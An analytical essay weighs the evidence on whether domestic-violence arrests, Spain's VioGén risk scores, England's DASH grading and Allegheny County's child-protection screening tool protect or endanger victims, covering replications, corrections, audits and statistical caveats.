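A mandatory arrest law requires police to arrest someone when they have good reason to believe that domestic violence has occurred. An experiment that began in Minneapolis in 1981 strongly influenced these laws. *Officer Discretion and Domestic Violence* (Isaacson, 2020) describes how officers at 314 incidents were randomly assigned to arrest the suspect, send him away for a few hours or advise the couple. The men they arrested were the least likely to offend again in the next six months. States began passing mandatory arrest laws before anyone had repeated the experiment. When researchers repeated it in five other cities, arrested men reoffended more in three cities and slightly less in the other two.

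*Laws Enacted Will Stay Enacted* (Brower, 2026) counts 29 states and the District of Columbia that still have mandatory arrest laws, and describes a consensus among scholars that the laws do more harm than good. The most alarming evidence for that view came from *Does the Certainty of Arrest Reduce Domestic Violence?* (Iyengar, 2007). Iyengar pointed out that a law can have different effects from an experiment, because victims can know about a law in advance and some may decide not to call the police, whereas nobody in the Minneapolis experiment knew beforehand that a call might lead to arrest.

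Iyengar studied killings because deaths are recorded even if victims call the police less often. She compared how killings changed in states that passed mandatory arrest laws with how they changed in other states from 1976 to 2003. Her main estimate was an increase of 0.8 killings by spouses and former spouses per 100,000 people, or 54 percent. A different statistical model gave 35 percent. Killings by friends, colleagues and strangers, which the laws should not affect, did not change significantly.

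In the journal version (2008), Iyengar considers two explanations. Victims may report less because they don't want their partner arrested, so police no longer interrupt the violence before it becomes fatal, or abusers may take revenge when they get home. To distinguish them, she looked at killings of other family members, many of them children. A teacher or doctor usually reports child abuse, so the child's fear of an arrest matters less. These killings fell by about 42 percent, which she took as support for the first explanation. But a father reported by a teacher also has less reason to punish his child, so the test does not separate the two explanations very well.

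The result surprised Iyengar. "For months I thought I must be coding something wrong," she told Harvard Magazine in *Litmus Test for a Law*. More than a decade later, Chin and Cunningham (2019), in *Revisiting the effect of warrantless domestic violence arrest laws*, updated the list of each state's law and found no evidence that mandatory arrest increased killings by partners. According to Isaacson, they also found a mistake in how Iyengar had merged the population data, and her result was no longer statistically significant once they fixed it. Isaacson reports that Iyengar acknowledged the problem in a published correction (Iyengar, 2019) but maintained that her theory was sound. Her finding on family killings also used per-capita rates, so the mistake may have affected it too.

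Isaacson reran the analysis five ways with Chin and Cunningham's data. The estimates for mandatory arrest laws ranged from 0.08 fewer killings per 100,000 people to 0.01 more, and none was statistically significant. Iyengar's original figure was ten times larger than any of them. Chin and Cunningham had found some evidence that discretionary laws, which let officers arrest without a warrant but don't require it, reduced killings of spouses. That finding also looks fragile, because the reduction almost disappeared when Isaacson let each state have its own trend over time.

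Researchers also disagree about which laws count as mandatory. Iyengar counted 14 states, while Chin and Cunningham counted 22. Arizona, for instance, requires an arrest if there is an injury or a weapon and otherwise leaves the choice to the officer. *Mandatory, Preferred, or Discretionary* (Zeoli, Norris and Brenner, 2011) compared three ways of classifying the laws because there was no agreed method. However, Isaacson's own classification made little difference to the overall result.

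The claim that mandatory arrest laws cause killings no longer has good support. The laws may still do harm in other ways, and the consensus that Brower describes does not depend on killings alone. By contrast, De Assis, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Fatal Strangulation Laws and Intimate Partner Homicides*, found evidence that laws against non-fatal strangulation strengthened the police response and helped prevent killings.

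### Early deaths in Milwaukee

People sometimes cite a result from one of the repeat experiments as proof that arrest kills victims. In Milwaukee in 1987 and 1988, officers received sealed envelopes with instructions to either arrest or only warn a man suspected of a minor assault. They followed these instructions 98 percent of the time. Sherman and Harris (2014), in *Increased death rates of domestic violence victims from arresting vs. warning suspects*, looked up the 1,125 victims in death records 23 years later. Of the 754 victims whose partners officers were told to arrest, 70 (9.3 percent) had died, compared with 21 of the 371 (5.7 percent) in the warning group. Victims in the arrest group were 64 percent more likely to have died (95 percent confidence interval 2 to 163 percent).

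Retaliatory killing cannot explain that gap. Only three of the 91 deaths were murders, two in the arrest group and one in the warning group, which is the same rate in both. Heart disease killed 19 victims in the arrest group and four in the warning group, and other internal illnesses killed 23 and four. Neither difference was statistically significant on its own. The three murders are not evidence that arrest affects the risk of murder, though they are too few to rule out an effect.

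Sherman and Harris suggest that seeing the arrest added to the trauma of the violence, and that years of stress damaged the victims' health. Police handcuffed most of the suspects in front of the victims. Victims also died at a higher rate when officers held the man for the usual 11 hours or so than when they held him for about four and a half, though that difference may be due to chance. Nobody measured the victims' stress after the arrests, so this explanation is a guess.

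Compared with a warning, arrest was associated with a 98 percent higher death rate among African American victims and a 9 percent higher rate among white victims. The difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance, because their confidence intervals overlap widely. The interval for African American victims runs from a 10 percent increase to more than three times the rate, and the interval for white victims runs from about half the rate to more than double. The evidence of a racial disparity is therefore not as clear as Sherman and Harris suggest. The most striking difference was among African American victims who had jobs, of whom 14 of 125 died in the arrest group and none of 67 died in the warning group. But this was one of 22 such comparisons, and the researchers had not predicted it.

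The overall result also needs caution, and Sherman and Harris describe the study as exploratory. Despite random assignment, the groups differed at the start in how many partners had jobs and how many partners and victims had been in trouble with the police. Adjusting for these differences raised the effect to 85 percent, but the groups may also have differed in ways nobody recorded. Until someone finds the same pattern in another city, the result is a reason to follow victims' health after an arrest, but we can learn little from it about revenge.

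### Fewer repeat calls in the West Midlands

The strongest evidence against the fear of retaliation comes from Amaral and colleagues, who studied 124,216 emergency calls about domestic violence in the West Midlands from 2011 to 2016. Officers made arrests at only 3.1 percent of these incidents. A simple comparison shows no difference in later calls between men they arrested and men they didn't. This comparison is as weak as the one of hospital patients, because officers tend to arrest the more dangerous men.

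The researchers therefore used the same method as the Allegheny County study, with police teams in place of doctors. Some teams arrest more readily than others, and the nearest available team goes to each urgent call. The dispatcher sees officers' identification numbers on a map but not their names or backgrounds. Once the researchers adjust for the time, place and urgency of the call, the assignment of teams is close to random.

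The result applies to borderline cases, about 4 percent of the calls. Without an arrest, an estimated 96 percent of these households would have had another emergency call within a year. An arrest reduced that share by 49 percentage points, or 51 percent. An earlier version of the study (2022), with 183,000 calls, found a drop of 50 percent.

Without an arrest, about 23 percent of borderline cases led to another call in the first 48 hours, and arrest prevented almost all of these calls. Police in England can normally hold someone for 24 hours without charge, and for up to 96 hours in serious cases, so the man was absent for part of that time. If he took revenge on his release, calls should have risen in the following week, but arrest reduced the share of cases with another call from the fifth to the twelfth day by 23 percentage points, from an expected 28 percent. The share stayed lower after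 that, although the estimate for the second half of the year is too uncertain to rely on.

Arrest also raised a man's chance of facing a criminal charge from 2 to 12 percent. That rise is too small to explain all the missing calls, but men may have behaved better while under investigation. In a separate study of criminal charges, Black and colleagues also found less repeat violence.

Calls might fall while the violence continued if the man came home and frightened his partner so badly that she never called again. Amaral and colleagues worked out two other changes that should appear in that case. A frightened victim would put up with more before calling, so the calls that still came in would be more serious. A larger share of calls would also come from neighbours and other third parties, because an abuser can threaten his partner more easily than he can threaten them.

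Calls that the police graded as most urgent fell by 67 percent, while less urgent calls rose slightly, though not significantly. This is the opposite of the shift expected if arrest had silenced victims, and a formal test rejected that explanation (p = 0.036). Victims' own calls fell by 36 percent and other people's by 57 percent, a difference that could be due to chance but gives no sign that victims were silenced.

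These checks are persuasive but not conclusive. The p-value comes from a one-sided test, which looks for a change in only one direction, and the result would not have been significant in a conventional two-sided test. The reasoning also holds only if neighbours notice as much after an arrest as before. An abuser who has learned to be quieter, or who has switched from hitting to threats, would also prompt fewer urgent calls and fewer calls from neighbours. Even so, less violence is the simpler explanation for a drop of this size.

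Strict teams might be protecting women in some way other than arrest, so the researchers adjusted for how long each team stayed, whether it recommended an investigation and whether it gave advice. The effect of arrest hardly changed, and none of the other actions made much difference to later calls.

These findings don't justify arresting everyone. In about 94 percent of the incidents no team would have made an arrest, and Amaral and colleagues warn against assuming that the benefit would hold if police made arrests in 20 percent of them. They also warn that results may differ in the United States, where police already arrest more readily. The officers in the study could choose whether to arrest and seldom did, so a law that removed the choice could have quite different effects. The study measured emergency calls, so it doesn't show whether arrest changed the number of women who died.

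### Why victims avoid asking for help

Every household in the West Midlands study had already had one emergency call, and police data miss the women for whom nobody ever calls. In a US survey that Dugan and colleagues cite, more than 73 percent of women whom a partner had physically assaulted did not report it to the police, most often because they thought the police couldn't help. Another survey, which Iyengar cites, found that fear of reprisal was the most common reason for not reporting. The difference matters because a more forceful police response might encourage calls from women who doubt the police can help but discourage calls from women who fear reprisal.

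Victims have other reasons to fear an intervention. Brower describes the case of Nora Harding, whose boyfriend took her phone and pinned her to the bed. She had scratched him while trying to get the phone back. The police saw the scratches and could not tell who had started the fight. The law required them to arrest someone, so they arrested both. Iyengar reports that in many areas women made up nearly 20 percent of those arrested for domestic violence, and that over half of these women had been victims before. A conviction can get an immigrant deported, and an arrest can lose a mother custody of her children. In two Michigan cities, according to a study Iyengar cites, women who had called the police once were significantly less likely to call again. The study suggests that their partners may have punished them for the first call.

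But forceful policies don't always discourage victims from reporting abuse. Some prosecutors have a "no-drop" policy of continuing with a case even if the victim asks them to stop. Amaral and colleagues cite a study which found that such policies increased reporting. One possible reason is that an abuser gains little by threatening his partner into withdrawing a complaint if she can't.

Laws that require doctors and other professionals to report partner violence take away a different choice. A woman may go to a hospital because she doesn't want to involve the police, but if the doctor must report her injuries, she can't get treatment without involving them. In research that Iyengar cites, many women saw no benefit in mandatory arrest, no-drop prosecution or mandatory medical reporting, and said that such laws might make them less willing to report in future. This is evidence about attitudes,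 and it doesn't show how many women stayed away from a doctor or how many of them came to harm as a result.

Iyengar's argument about children helps explain why these laws may work differently for adults. A child doesn't decide whether to go to school, so a teacher may notice abuse even if the child fears the consequences. An adult who knows that her doctor must report the abuse can cancel the appointment, and then she loses medical care as well as protection. A hospital that used software to find victims would have the same problem if patients learned that a flag automatically led to a call to the police. Its staff might also see fewer flags and wrongly conclude that violence had fallen.

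### Access, time and the source of the report

Whether an intervention protects or endangers a woman seems to depend first on whether it removes the man's access to her. In the American cities, policies that favoured arrest were associated with fewer killings, while prosecutors' willingness to take cases was associated with more. In the West Midlands, arrest reduced repeat calls, but advice and recommending an investigation had little effect. When officials visit but leave the man in the house, the visit gives him a grievance and he still has the opportunity to act on it.

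How long the abuser is gone probably matters too. In Milwaukee, one of the three cities where arrested men went on to offend more, police released suspects after a few hours and prosecutors pursued only 5 percent of the cases. In the West Midlands, custody could cover most of the 48 hours in which violence was most likely to resume, and an investigation often followed. The comparison is loose because the two places differ in many ways besides custody. No experiment has tested how long an abuser must be away for the danger to pass, and danger that comes from a separation may last for months.

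There is less evidence on whether it matters that the action reveals who made the report. About two-thirds of the domestic violence calls in the West Midlands came from someone other than the victim. Urgent repeat calls fell by about 81 percent after an arrest that followed the victim's own call, and by about 68 percent after one that followed someone else's. If men took revenge on whoever had called, arrest should have reduced these calls by less when the victim had called. Both estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that a victim's call need not endanger her when an arrest follows. They are less reassuring about visits that end without an arrest, when the man stays at home and has time to wonder who reported him. An agency can sometimes hide the source of a report, but that won't help if only his partner could have known what was reported.

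A visit prompted by software could easily go wrong in all of these ways. Officers who answer an emergency call may find an injury or a witness, which gives them grounds for an arrest. If they visit because of a high risk score, when no one has reported an incident, they will usually find neither. They will talk to the man and leave, and he will be alone with the person he is most likely to blame for the visit.

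## Low risk scores given to women who have reported abuse

When a woman reports her partner to the police, he may retaliate. If a low risk score then leads the police to give her little protection, she may be in more danger than if she had not reported him.

The best-documented example is VioGén, the system that Spanish police use when a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner. It began operating in July 2007 and covers all of Spain except Catalonia and the Basque Country, which have their own systems.

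### From questionnaire to protection

An officer interviews the woman, consults police databases and any witnesses, and marks each of 35 risk indicators as present or absent. These include weapons, jealousy, addiction, suicide threats by the man, and whether the woman has told him in the past six months that she wants to leave. Each indicator has a weight, and the software adds up the weights of those present. Until recently the total put her at one of five levels: negligible, low, medium, high or extreme.

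Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) describes how the developers set the risk levels for an earlier version of the system, using the cases of 3,907 women from the autumn of 2015. They wanted few women who would suffer another attack to fall in the bottom level, and most serious cases to rank above medium. They also wanted the number of women at each level to match the resources the police had to protect them, so a "low" rating partly reflects those resources.

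Some victims' organisations think a low rating should not exist. Carme Vidal Estruel of Tamaia, an association in Barcelona, argues in AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) that a woman is at maximum risk when she reports, because the man realises he is losing his hold on her. The software can't detect this danger by comparing women who have all reported. At best, a low rating means that a woman is in less danger than others who have gone to the police, though she may still be in more danger than she was before she reported.

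The risk level determines how soon the police must reassess her and what protection she gets in the meantime. Eticas gives the deadlines, and a New York Times investigation that The Star republished in 2024 describes much of the protection.

| Level | Next assessment due within | Typical protection |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 60 days | Follow-up calls and occasional checks |
| Medium | 30 days | More frequent contact with the police |
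| High | 7 days | Patrols near her home and monitoring of the man |
| Extreme | 72 hours | Round-the-clock police protection |

A new incident triggers a fresh assessment before the deadline. Officers may raise the risk level the software proposes but may not lower it. In a 2014 study cited by Eticas, officers left the level unchanged in 95 percent of cases. That figure is old, and it doesn't show whether officers deferred to the software or agreed with it. Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher who studies how AI influences human decisions, suggests that people should state their own decision before they see the software's. This would also show how often the score changes an officer's mind.

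The police send the form and the score to prosecutors and judges. Only a judge can issue a restraining order or make a man wear an electronic tag, so a low score can affect a woman's protection a second time in court.

### Lina and two other women

BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* reports that in January 2025 Lina, who lived in Benalmádena in southern Spain, told the police that her former partner had been threatening her at home and had raised his hand that day as if to hit her. The police's algorithm, VioGén, put her at medium risk, which gave an officer 30 days to follow up. A judge in Málaga refused her request for an order to keep him away from her and out of her home. She wanted to change the locks. Three weeks later, on 9 February, he allegedly let himself in with his key, and the home was soon on fire. Lina died. Her mother and children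 escaped, as did her former partner, whom police arrested.

If Lina had been rated high risk, she would have had a follow-up within a week, while she was still alive. It might not have saved her, because a visit from an officer would not have taken away the man's key. A restraining order might have done more, but nobody outside the court knows whether her rating influenced the judge. Another Málaga judge, María del Carmen Gutiérrez, told the BBC that VioGén is one of several things she considers. She sometimes grants orders to women with low ratings and refuses them to women with high ones.

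A medium rating can also cover very serious danger. Since 2019 the software has run a second calculation to identify men who may kill or gravely injure their victims, and the police label these cases "of special relevance". *En España hay 111.166 casos activos y supervisados de víctimas de violencia* (Baena, 2026) reports interior ministry figures showing 14,046 such cases at the end of August 2026, of which 12,915 were rated medium risk. The label alerts judges and prosecutors and comes with a recommendation for a further expert assessment, but the police timetable still depends on the risk rating, which in those 12,915 cases was medium, the same as Lina's.

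Two cases from the New York Times investigation show the influence of a score more clearly. In 2016 Stefany González Escarraman went to the police near Seville after her husband had punched and choked her. VioGén rated her risk negligible. The next day a judge denied her a restraining order, citing that rating and her husband's lack of a criminal record. Her husband stabbed her to death about a month later. In 2020 her family won a case against the state for failing to assess her risk properly and to protect her.

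In January 2022, Lobna Hemid's husband beat her with a piece of a shoe rack. She got a restraining order, but her risk score was low. Her family and friends say he largely ignored the order, moved to a flat less than 500 metres away and kept threatening her. Her brother-in-law says that when he appealed to her public lawyer, the lawyer told him the police "won't do anything, it has a low risk score". Her husband killed her seven weeks after she reported the abuse. If this account is accurate, the low score helped keep her from getting protection even after her family had warned that she was in danger.

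The information behind that score was probably incomplete. A police report noted that Hemid was tired and wanted to go home, and her neighbours said nobody had interviewed them. Another woman, Luz, repeatedly received low ratings because she knew some of the officers and was too frightened and ashamed to tell them everything. After a specialist lawyer helped her, her rating rose to extreme and she got round-the-clock protection. A woman who is in danger if she speaks can therefore receive too low a score because she withholds information.

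### What the killings reveal about the score

In 2024 Spain had about 92,000 active cases in VioGén, the system its police use to assess a woman's risk of further abuse, and 83 percent were rated negligible or low risk. According to the interior ministry, about 8 percent of women rated negligible risk and 14 percent of those rated low risk had reported further harm. Since 2007, partners or former partners had killed at least 247 women whom the police had assessed with VioGén. The ministry would not disclose these women's ratings, but the New York Times found ratings for 98 women in judicial reports on killings, and 55 of those ratings were negligible or low.

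When most women have low ratings, many of the deaths will occur among them even if the ratings are informative, so we can't conclude that the software got more than half of these cases wrong. The table compares the 98 killings with what we would expect if the ratings were unrelated to danger.

| Rating | Share of active cases | Expected killings if ratings were uninformative | Actual killings |
|---|---|---|---|
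| Negligible or low | 83% | 81 | 55 |
| Medium, high or extreme | 17% | 17 | 43 |

By this rough calculation, women with a higher rating died at nearly four times the rate of the others. The true ratio could be larger, because a greater share of ratings were low in earlier years, when many of these killings happened. Extra protection may also have saved some women with higher ratings, which would make the ratings look less accurate than they were. But a count of active cases on one date misses women who had a high rating for only a few weeks, and including them would reduce the ratio.

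AlgorithmWatch reports that 14 of 15 women killed after reporting abuse had been rated at low or negligible risk, according to a leaked judicial document from 2014. That is 93 percent, almost the same as the 94 percent of all active cases with those ratings a year later. But 15 deaths are too few to show whether the score was uninformative or moderately good, and the developers have since revised the risk-scoring software.

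The ministry objects to judging VioGén by killings, pointing out that some happened more than a year after the first assessment and that in others the killer was a different partner. Killings are also very rare, at about 3 for every 10,000 women who report abuse, so some women who are later killed will score below any practical cut-off. Repeat attacks are easier to predict, and a 2017 study by a team from the ministry found an AUC between 0.658 and 0.8 for them.

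Whether VioGén raised anyone's risk depends on what the police would have done without it, so its accuracy alone can't answer the question. Antonio Pueyo, a psychologist who advises the programme, says that investigations used to depend on the individual officer's experience. Because officers aren't allowed to assign a lower risk level than the software does, it can guarantee some women more protection than an indifferent officer would have given them. Other women may have lost protection because an officer who would otherwise have acted accepted a low score. The published figures can't show which is more common.

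### The fall in repeat attacks

The ministry's main evidence for VioGén is that repeat attacks have fallen from 40 percent of gender violence cases to about 15 percent since 2007. Juan José López-Ossorio, a psychologist who helped create the system and works for the ministry, says there would be more violence and more killings without it.

A fall of this size is encouraging, but VioGén may not be the cause. The mix of cases may have changed. Suppose the police once handled 200 severe cases a year, of which 80 (40 percent) led to another attack. Later, women become more willing to report, and the police also handle 500 milder cases, of which 25 lead to another attack. The overall rate is now 105 out of 700, or 15 percent, although nobody is safer. The real caseload may have changed much less than in this invented example. Such a change would not count against the system either, since encouraging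 women to report earlier could be an achievement in itself.

Courts, policing and public attitudes could also have changed over the same years, and the police can't count attacks on women who have stopped calling them. A fairer test would compare similar women who received different levels of protection, as the Allegheny County study did for hospital patients. López-Ossorio says that violence becomes much less likely once a woman has reported abuse and has police protection. That may be true, but women often go to the police just after a serious attack, and some of the violence would subside even without protection.

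### An audit without the data

In 2018, Eticas, a Spanish organisation that studies the social effects of algorithms, offered to do a free, confidential internal audit of VioGén. The ministry did not take up the offer, so Eticas carried out an external audit with the Ana Bella Foundation, a network of women who have survived abuse. The audit used public records of killings, interviews with 31 women who had been through the system, and a survey of seven lawyers.

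More than 80 percent of the women described problems with the questionnaire. Some had answered it in shock straight after an attack, and one had an anxiety attack while answering and had to go to hospital. About 35 percent never learned their risk level. A woman who doesn't know that her rating is low can't challenge it or make her own plans for the weeks when the police will do little. One migrant woman said that officers first refused her complaint and told her to go back to her country. She travelled to another city, where police accepted the complaint and VioGén rated her as high risk.

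Eticas says that when a migrant woman without papers reports abuse, the authorities begin deportation proceedings if a court doesn't confirm the violence and grant a protection order. When a low score makes an order less likely, it may therefore increase her risk of deportation as well as her risk of another attack.

The interviews are good evidence of how incomplete answers get into the system, but not of how often this happens. The women came from a survivors' network in four regions, and those with bad experiences may have been more eager to take part.

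The audit's figures on killings are weaker evidence about the software. Eticas examined 126 women who had reported abuse before a partner or former partner killed them between 2009 and 2019. It counted a death as a false negative if the woman had no protection. It lists whether each woman got a protection order, but not her VioGén rating. If a judge refused an order to a woman with a high rating and she was then killed, her death would therefore count as a failure of the algorithm.

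López-Ossorio dismissed the findings, asking the BBC how anyone could interpret the data without access to it. The criticism is fair, but his own ministry had the data and didn't let Eticas use it. He also fears that an external audit could endanger the women whose cases are on file. This justifies strict security, but it doesn't explain why a confidential internal audit would be unacceptable. Eticas notes that most studies of VioGén come from people who helped develop it or work for the ministry or the police.

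### Changes since 2025

In January 2025 the government announced an updated system, VioGén 2. The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports that the update removed the "negligible" risk level, so the software can no longer rate a woman as facing no risk. Police must also enter more information, agencies can share it more easily, and some women receive personal protection plans.

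Removing the bottom level changed the labels more than it changed how protection was distributed. The official figures in the table come from Eticas for the earlier years and from *VioGén vigila 107.000 casos y arrastra fallos de protección* (Elia, 2026) for October 2026.

| | 2015 | 2021 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active cases | 52,005 | 69,469 | 106,992 |
| Negligible | 68% | 45% | Abolished |
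| Low | 26% | 42% | 84% |
| Medium | 5.6% | 12% | 15% |
| High or extreme | 0.2% | 0.9% | 1.0% |

The share of women rated at medium risk or above has almost tripled since 2015, while the caseload has doubled. The figures can't show whether women now face more danger or the software has become more cautious. Either way, the police have many more women to reassess every month. A police union told the New York Times in 2024 that in some places one officer was responsible for more than 100 victims.

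By 23 November 2026, partners or former partners had killed 47 women in Spain that year, according to the official count that Elia reports. Thirteen of the women had made an earlier complaint, and eight had restraining orders in force when they died, which protect women only if someone enforces them. The other 34 women, or 72 percent, had made no complaint. Eticas found almost the same share for 2009 to 2019. A low risk score after reporting therefore can't explain most of these deaths.

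The count had risen to 50 by 27 November, two more than in the whole of 2025, according to El Plural's *España sufre 50 mujeres asesinadas por violencia de género* (2026). A death in Vigo took it to 51 by 2 December, according to El Español's *El Ministerio de Igualdad condena el feminicidio por violencia de género* (2026). A change of a few deaths from one year to the next is weak evidence about the software's performance.

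Madrid's regional government asked for an urgent review of VioGén and its algorithms in October 2026 because only 1 percent of active cases were rated high or extreme risk (López Quiroga, 2026, *Madrid pide revisar VioGén y sus algoritmos*). By late November, the region had recorded seven killings that year, three more than in all of 2025 (Europa Press, 2026, *La Comunidad de Madrid llega al 25N con siete mujeres asesinadas*).

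A review would be useful, but the 1 percent figure is weak evidence of a fault. The developers chose the cut-offs partly to fit police resources, so they intended the top category to be small. Lowering the cut-offs would put more women in it, but unless the police also got more staff, each woman there would receive less protection. Other parts of the system are already short of resources. *Las unidades de valoración de víctimas de violencia de género están saturadas* (Bolaños, 2026) reports that Spain's chief prosecutor for violence against women calls VioGén 2 a "good" tool, but that the units that should assess victims in more depth are overloaded or don't yet exist.

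### Does a higher rating protect anyone in England?

A woman given a low rating loses only the protection that a higher one would have brought. If that protection doesn't work, a mistaken low rating does less harm than it seems to. Researchers in England have tested this with data from Greater Manchester Police.

Most English police forces use a questionnaire called DASH (Domestic Abuse, Stalking, Harassment and Honour-Based Violence). An officer asks 27 questions at the scene, then grades the case as standard, medium or high risk, using the answers and their own judgement. No software calculates the grade. High-risk cases go to a meeting of local agencies, which may offer safety planning, housing or help with a restraining order.

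*Criminal Charges, Risk Assessment, and Violent Recidivism in Cases of Domestic Abuse* (Black, Grogger and colleagues, 2023) examines 154,102 incidents between partners or former partners from 2014 to 2018. After 13 percent of them, the police recorded another incident involving injury or a sexual offence between the same two people within a year. The rate was 16.5 percent after a high-risk grade and 12.6 percent after a lower one. Officers may have given the high-risk grade to women who were already in more danger, so the difference does not show that the services that followed made things worse.

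To correct for this, the researchers used about 80 facts about each incident, including injuries, earlier violence and questionnaire answers. They estimated how likely the police were to grade each case as high risk, then gave more weight to lower-graded cases that closely resembled the high-risk ones. The difference almost disappeared, with the rate of repeat violence only 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points lower in cases graded high risk, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Using the same method, they estimated that charging the man reduced repeat violence by about 5 percentage points, or roughly 40 percent. The estimate was the same when they ignored the first four days, so short-term detention can't explain it.

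When the police graded a case as high risk but brought no charge, repeat violence was 1.6 percentage points more common than in similar cases with neither a high-risk grade nor a charge. Some men may have retaliated because agencies got involved, while facing no charge themselves. Alternatively, officers may have noticed danger that the records didn't capture, or women with a support worker may have been more willing to report the next attack. Grogger (2024), in *An Assessment of Risk Assessment in Cases of Domestic Abuse*, reports that a search for groups of cases in which the services backfired found none.

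This method works only if the records contain everything important that influenced the officers, so it is weaker than the West Midlands study's comparison of police teams that arrived more or less by chance. Still, the evidence suggests that in Manchester a woman with a mistakenly low grade lost little protection from violence on average, while a woman whose partner was not charged may have lost a lot. The same might not be true in Spain, where a high or extreme rating can bring patrols or a police guard, but nobody has published a comparable test there.

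### When a successful prediction looks like a mistake

The Manchester services may also have achieved so little because officers chose the wrong women to receive them. Turner, Medina and Brown found that officers' predictions based on DASH were little better than random. Grogger puts their AUC at 0.515 and reports that officers missed 89 percent of the cases that led to serious repeat violence. That miss rate is high partly because officers graded only about 9 percent of cases as high risk. Picking that many at random would have missed about 91 percent.

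Statistical models trained on police records did better, with an AUC of up to 0.64, and missed as few as 24 percent of the serious cases. But a model with that AUC can miss so few only if it also flags about half of the women who would suffer no serious repeat violence. A police force that can help only one woman in eleven couldn't act on so many flags.

These measures may also be unfair to the officers, because when the services prevent an attack, the officer's correct prediction looks like a false alarm. Researchers call this a censoring problem.

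Grogger, Jordan and Kirchmaier (2026), in *Explaining the Predictive Performance of Police in Cases of Domestic Abuse*, developed a way to correct for the effect of high-risk services on outcomes. Grogger's 2024 presentation of the work describes the main steps. A machine-learning method called a causal forest compares otherwise similar cases with and without the services to estimate their effect in each case. The researchers combine that estimate with the actual outcome to work out what would probably have happened without the services. They then compare the officers' predictions with these estimated outcomes.

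Suppose officers grade 100 similar women as high risk and 10 of them suffer a serious attack. The officers appear to have been right about 10 women and wrong about 90. But if the services the women received cut each woman's risk by 5 percentage points, about 15 would have suffered a serious attack without those services. About five of the 90 apparent false alarms were therefore correct predictions, although nobody can tell which ones.

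In the Manchester data, the correction moved the results in the expected direction, but the officers' performance remained poor and in some cases was worse than chance. This is unsurprising if Black and colleagues are right that the services had almost no effect, because there would be few prevented attacks to add back. But both studies would underestimate how many attacks the services prevented if officers gave high-risk grades for good reasons that were never recorded.

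The officers gave too much weight to vivid facts, such as an injury or a threat to kill, and too little to alcohol and drug problems, which predicted further violence but were common, appearing in nearly 40 percent of incidents. More skilled officers improved their predictions with information from outside the questionnaire, while less skilled ones made theirs worse with it. VioGén's rule that officers may only raise a rating would let the more skilled officers help women whom the software had underrated, but it would also let the less skilled ones send patrols to the wrong homes.

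A similar correction for VioGén would require data on each woman's risk rating, the protection she received and what happened to her afterwards. The Spanish interior ministry has much of this data but has seldom let outside researchers use it.

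## Child protection scores and the separation of families

Child protection agencies can underestimate the danger to a child and leave the child unprotected, as police can with a woman. They can also overestimate it and break up a family that was coping. Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, calculated that in California from 2014 to 2019, most children with a first confirmed case of abuse or neglect had been the subject of an earlier report that nobody investigated. Agencies therefore have good reason to want help choosing which reports to investigate. Parents are right to worry about how agencies choose, because an investigation can end with a court taking the child away.

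### From the hotline to a possible removal

The best-known tool for making this choice is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, from the same Pennsylvania county as the study of psychiatric patients. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes it as the first automated risk model to support child protection decisions. The county began using it in August 2016.

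A case starts when a teacher, doctor, relative or neighbour calls a hotline. If the caller alleges abuse as state law defines it, the county must investigate. A call screener decides whether to investigate the other reports, which mostly concern neglect and make up about 85 percent of reports in the researchers' data. Between 2010 and 2019, screeners sent 44 percent of these neglect reports for investigation.

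An investigator then visits the home and talks to people who know the family, and must reach a conclusion within 60 days. The agency may close the matter, offer or require services, keep monitoring the family, or ask a court to remove the child. In 9.2 percent of the neglect reports the county investigated, at least one child entered foster care within three months.

The screener uses the risk score only when deciding whether to investigate a neglect report. The software uses records on everyone named in the report, including earlier reports, court and jail records, data from other county services and the child's birth record. It doesn't use race. It gives each child in the home a score from 1 to 20, and the household's highest score determines what the screener sees.

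| Highest score in the household | What the screener sees | Default decision |
|---|---|---|
| 18 to 20, with a child aged 16 or under | A "high risk" notice without a number | Investigate, unless a supervisor agrees not to |
| 12 or below, with no child aged 6 or under (rule since October 2019) | A "low risk" notice without a number | Don't investigate, though the screener may |
| Any other case | The number | None |

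Investigators and caseworkers don't see the score, and they work in different offices from the screeners. The score can therefore lead to a removal only indirectly, by bringing an investigator to a home that nobody would otherwise have visited.

### Why it matters that the score predicts removal

*Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, a public page from the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, describes the software's score as an estimate of the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years. According to a more precise technical document from the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), the software estimates the chance of safety problems so serious that a judge will order the child's removal within two years. These outcomes differ because a child can suffer harm that no court hears about, and a court can remove a child who would have been safe at home.

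The developers chose to predict removal because an agency has no record of harm that nobody noticed, while a court order for removal is a fairly firm sign that several people were seriously worried. But removal is also a decision by the authorities, so software that learns to predict it will also learn their habits.

Suppose an agency investigated 1,000 poor children and 1,000 better-off children, and 100 in each group were in serious danger. It removed 100 of the better-off children but 150 of the poor ones, because its staff were quicker to see a bare kitchen as neglect. Software trained on these removals will estimate a 15 percent risk for poor children and 10 percent for better-off children. If the staff don't change their habits, later removals will match these estimates, so comparing the two won't reveal the error.

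Leaving race out of the data doesn't solve this problem, because other records can carry the same information. A family that pays for private drug treatment leaves fewer records in county databases than one that uses a public clinic. The software could also learn existing bias. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite Michigan research that found calls about Black children were 55 percent more likely to end in foster care than calls about white children with the same potential for future maltreatment.

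Poor families might also get higher scores for reasons other than bias. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center (2025), a growing body of research shows that low income itself causes some maltreatment. If so, a family with a high score may need money more than an investigation. A screener can't tell from the score which would help, because a risk estimate doesn't predict the effect of acting on it.

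The best evidence that such scores reflect real danger comes from a similar tool in Colorado. Grimon and Mills compared its scores with hospital records, which the tool's developers did not have. Children with higher scores later had more hospital visits of the kinds associated with maltreatment, across the main racial and income groups. A child protection agency doesn't decide which children get injured, so the scores must reflect more than the agency's own habits, though they could still be too high for some groups.

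Most of the Colorado tool's predictive power comes from a household's past contact with child protection, so even an investigation that found nothing may raise a family's next score.

### What removal does to children in borderline cases

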